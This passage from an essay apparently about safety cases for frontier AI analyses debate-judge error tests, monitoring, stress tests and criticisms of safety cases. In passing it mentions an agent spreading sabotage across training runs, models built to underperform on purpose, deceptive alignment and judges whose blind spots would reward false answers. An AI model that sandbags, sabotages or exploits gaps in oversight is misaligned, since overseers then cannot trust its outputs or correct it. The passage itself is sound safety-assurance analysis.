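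| Status | Open: nobody has run this test |
| If it is false | Dangerous failure: training rewards false answers, and the debates look normal |
| Response | Stop accepting papers, and recheck all those accepted since the last test that the judges passed |
| Monitoring | 300 fresh debates with known answers every month; suspend the agent at seven or more wrong majorities |
| Owner | The head of human evaluation, by name, with the power to suspend the agent |
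| Expiry | After three months, or at once if the judges, the debate rules or the type of question change, or if training since the test exceeds 10% of the original amount |

The test uses 628 debates because, if the true share of misjudged debates were above 1%, the chance of two or fewer wrong majorities would be under 5%. Judges who get 0.5% of debates wrong would meet the 1% limit but still fail the test about 60% of the time, so a developer who expects to be near the limit needs a bigger test.

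The test uses panels of 15 judges to separate systematic error from random error. If each judge errs at random 20% of the time, a majority of five would be wrong in about 6% of debates, and the test would misclassify those errors as systematic bias. A majority of 15 would be wrong in only about 0.4%.

The test has to use trained debaters that have learned to persuade these same judges or very similar ones, just as a test of raters in human feedback has to use trained systems.

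If the true share is 1%, the monthly check raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the share has risen to 5%, the check almost always detects it. If it has only doubled to 2%, the check detects it in about four months out of ten, so a small drift could go undetected for some time.

The 1% is also an average. If the judges were always wrong about one narrow topic that made up 0.2% of the test, they would probably still pass, but an agent that spent an entire run on that topic could be wrong every time. The developer should set a limit for each main type of question, though this multiplies the number of debates needed.

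On present evidence, real judges would come nowhere near passing. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, groups of people who watched a debate and then voted were still wrong about 35% of the time. Specialists with more time may do much better, but their error rate would have to be about 35 times lower. An honest safety case would list this entry as open and the claim above it as unsupported.

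### Stress tests

The easiest stress test requires only the argument. To see which assumptions matter most, we drop one at a time, keep the rest, and check what still follows. Carey did this to the off-switch game by dropping the assumption that the programmers had typed the reward formula correctly. In the debate case, if we drop the limit on judges' error, the agent could be wrong about anything, and every claim that depends on its accuracy fails. If we drop the assumption that resetting the datacentre stops separate runs from coordinating, the count of errors within one run still holds, but the agent could spread sabotage over many runs.

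Testing the listed assumptions one at a time cannot find an assumption that is not on the list. It can also miss assumptions whose failures are harmless alone but dangerous together. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, which is manageable on paper, and the pairs to try first are those that could fail for the same reason. For example, the judges may share a blind spot with the people who write the test questions, in which case the test would miss it too.

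Fault injection measures whether a safeguard works, as RobotCorp's planted code changes would. In the debate case, if testers plant 300 flaws in sound research papers and the judges catch them all, we can be 95% confident that the judges miss fewer than about 1% of flaws of that kind. The result covers only flaws like the planted ones, which is a serious limitation because people can only plant flaws they can think of, and a capable model may find others. Jang and colleagues injected a fault into training itself when they built models that underperform on purpose.

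Interfaces need separate tests because a proof or careful analysis usually stops at them. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, a toolkit that tested only what the proofs relied on detected 13 of the 16 known bugs. In debate, one interface lies between the judge's screen and the training code. A tester can take a finished debate, swap the verdict, and check that the reward moves to the other side. If the reward has the wrong sign, even perfect judges would train the model to lie. A tester can also check the code that scores the 628 test debates by giving it a file in which every majority is wrong and seeing whether it reports a failure. These tests take hours rather than months, but they don't measure the quality of the judges.

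A counter-case is better at finding what the authors never considered, as the three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument did. For the entry above, a hostile team might start from the phrase "questions with known answers". People are probably good at judging questions whose answers they know, and the developer needs debate for questions they aren't good at judging. The developer could recreate part of the gap by choosing judges who know much less than the people who set the questions, but I don't see how this objection could go away completely. A strong counter-case can show that the evidence falls short of the claim, but not how unsafe the system is.

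Monitoring tests the assumption on the real system with its real users. In Hawkins's method, the designers write the claims that have to stay true in operation, and the operators supply the evidence. But the evidence comes late. If a company accepts 20 papers a month and checks its judges monthly, it may accept 20 bad papers before anyone notices. The interval between checks should depend on how much damage can happen in that time. If an assumption's first failure could be catastrophic, monitoring is not enough, however frequent the checks are.

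### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Reviewers have the same problem, because they start from the author's argument. The Nimrod safety case fits this description well, including the part played by its independent adviser. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

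One reply is that the objection would also count against the certification of civil aircraft. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf do not suffer badly from the same bias. They too look at evidence that a manufacturer has put together.

Hawkins accepts the objection and changes the process. Safety case authors must record challenges at every level, including the ones they reject, so that reviewers can see why they rejected them. This should help, but his paper only illustrates the method with a simple example and does not test whether it reduces bias. The author also still chooses the challenges. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", where people fill a safety case with minor defeaters that they can easily defeat and leave out the serious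 ones. This is a good reason to get some defeaters from people who would like to see the case fail.

Instead of safety cases, a critic in the same discussion preferred prescriptive rules based on historical precedent. This is a strong position where there is a long record of accidents to learn from, but frontier AI has hardly any such record. Rules can therefore cover only the few things people have already learned from failures, such as keeping graders away from a model's written reasoning. For everything else, someone has to argue that the system is safe, and it's better to make that argument in a form others can challenge.

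### Thin evidence and high costs

Nobody really knows whether safety cases make anything safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support them, but in *Safety Cases* they call the empirical evidence weak. The main study they found relied on published literature and on interviews in which people reported their own experience. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. A comparison between industries would be hard to interpret anyway, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case.

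Habli and colleagues reply that weak evidence of a benefit does not show that there is no benefit, and that most other safety activities have the same problem. Accidents are rare, and no company will build the same aircraft twice for an experiment. They suggest comparing safety cases with rival methods on outcomes that researchers can observe sooner, such as how well engineers understand the ways their software can contribute to a hazard. AI developers could go further, because planting faults in software is easy. They could give two teams the same flawed system, have only one team keep a register of assumptions, and count the flaws that each team finds. Until someone does this, the argument for the methods in this section rests on plausible reasoning and a few examples.

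The cost objection is that money spent on safety case documents can't be spent on repairs. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at over £3 million.

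Testing the entry for human judges would also take a lot of labour. If each judgement takes an hour, the first test takes 9,420 hours, or about five person-years, and the monthly check takes 4,500 hours, which is full-time work for about 30 people. To reduce this, the developer could show each debate to three judges and call in the other twelve only if one of the three gets it wrong. When most judges would get a debate wrong, the chance that all three get it right is below one in eight, so this shortcut misses few of the cases that matter.

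A more general answer is to match the effort to the danger. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. One line is often enough for an assumption that would fail safely. The full entry, with its tests and its 30 people, is for assumptions that would fail dangerously and without warning, and a safety case may have only a few of those. If a developer lacks the resources to test one of them, it should at least say so in the case.

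### Safety cases that begin at deployment

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the name and the diagrams but left out much of the method. In other industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. In AI, researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and answer by testing it. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash during tests. They fear that AI companies could produce the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave described.

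The proposed process would start from a list of hazards. The developer tries to remove each hazard, then to reduce its likelihood or severity, and then records the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) illustrates the process for deceptive alignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with separate branches for development, deployment and post-deployment. The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, so the diagram is a template rather than a safety case for a particular model.

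Feakins and colleagues also use this to answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. This is a fair account of the ideal, but Greenblatt is worried about what happens in practice, and the Nimrod example supports him.

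The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody can work out from a training plan whether the model will deceive people. Any AI safety case will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model than aviation relies on tests of finished aircraft. The field has also begun to move in the direction that Feakins and colleagues want. OpenAI, for example, has proposed safety documentation during training.

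Some assumptions need to be checked before deployment. For example, if nobody recorded what the graders received during training, later testing can't recover that information.
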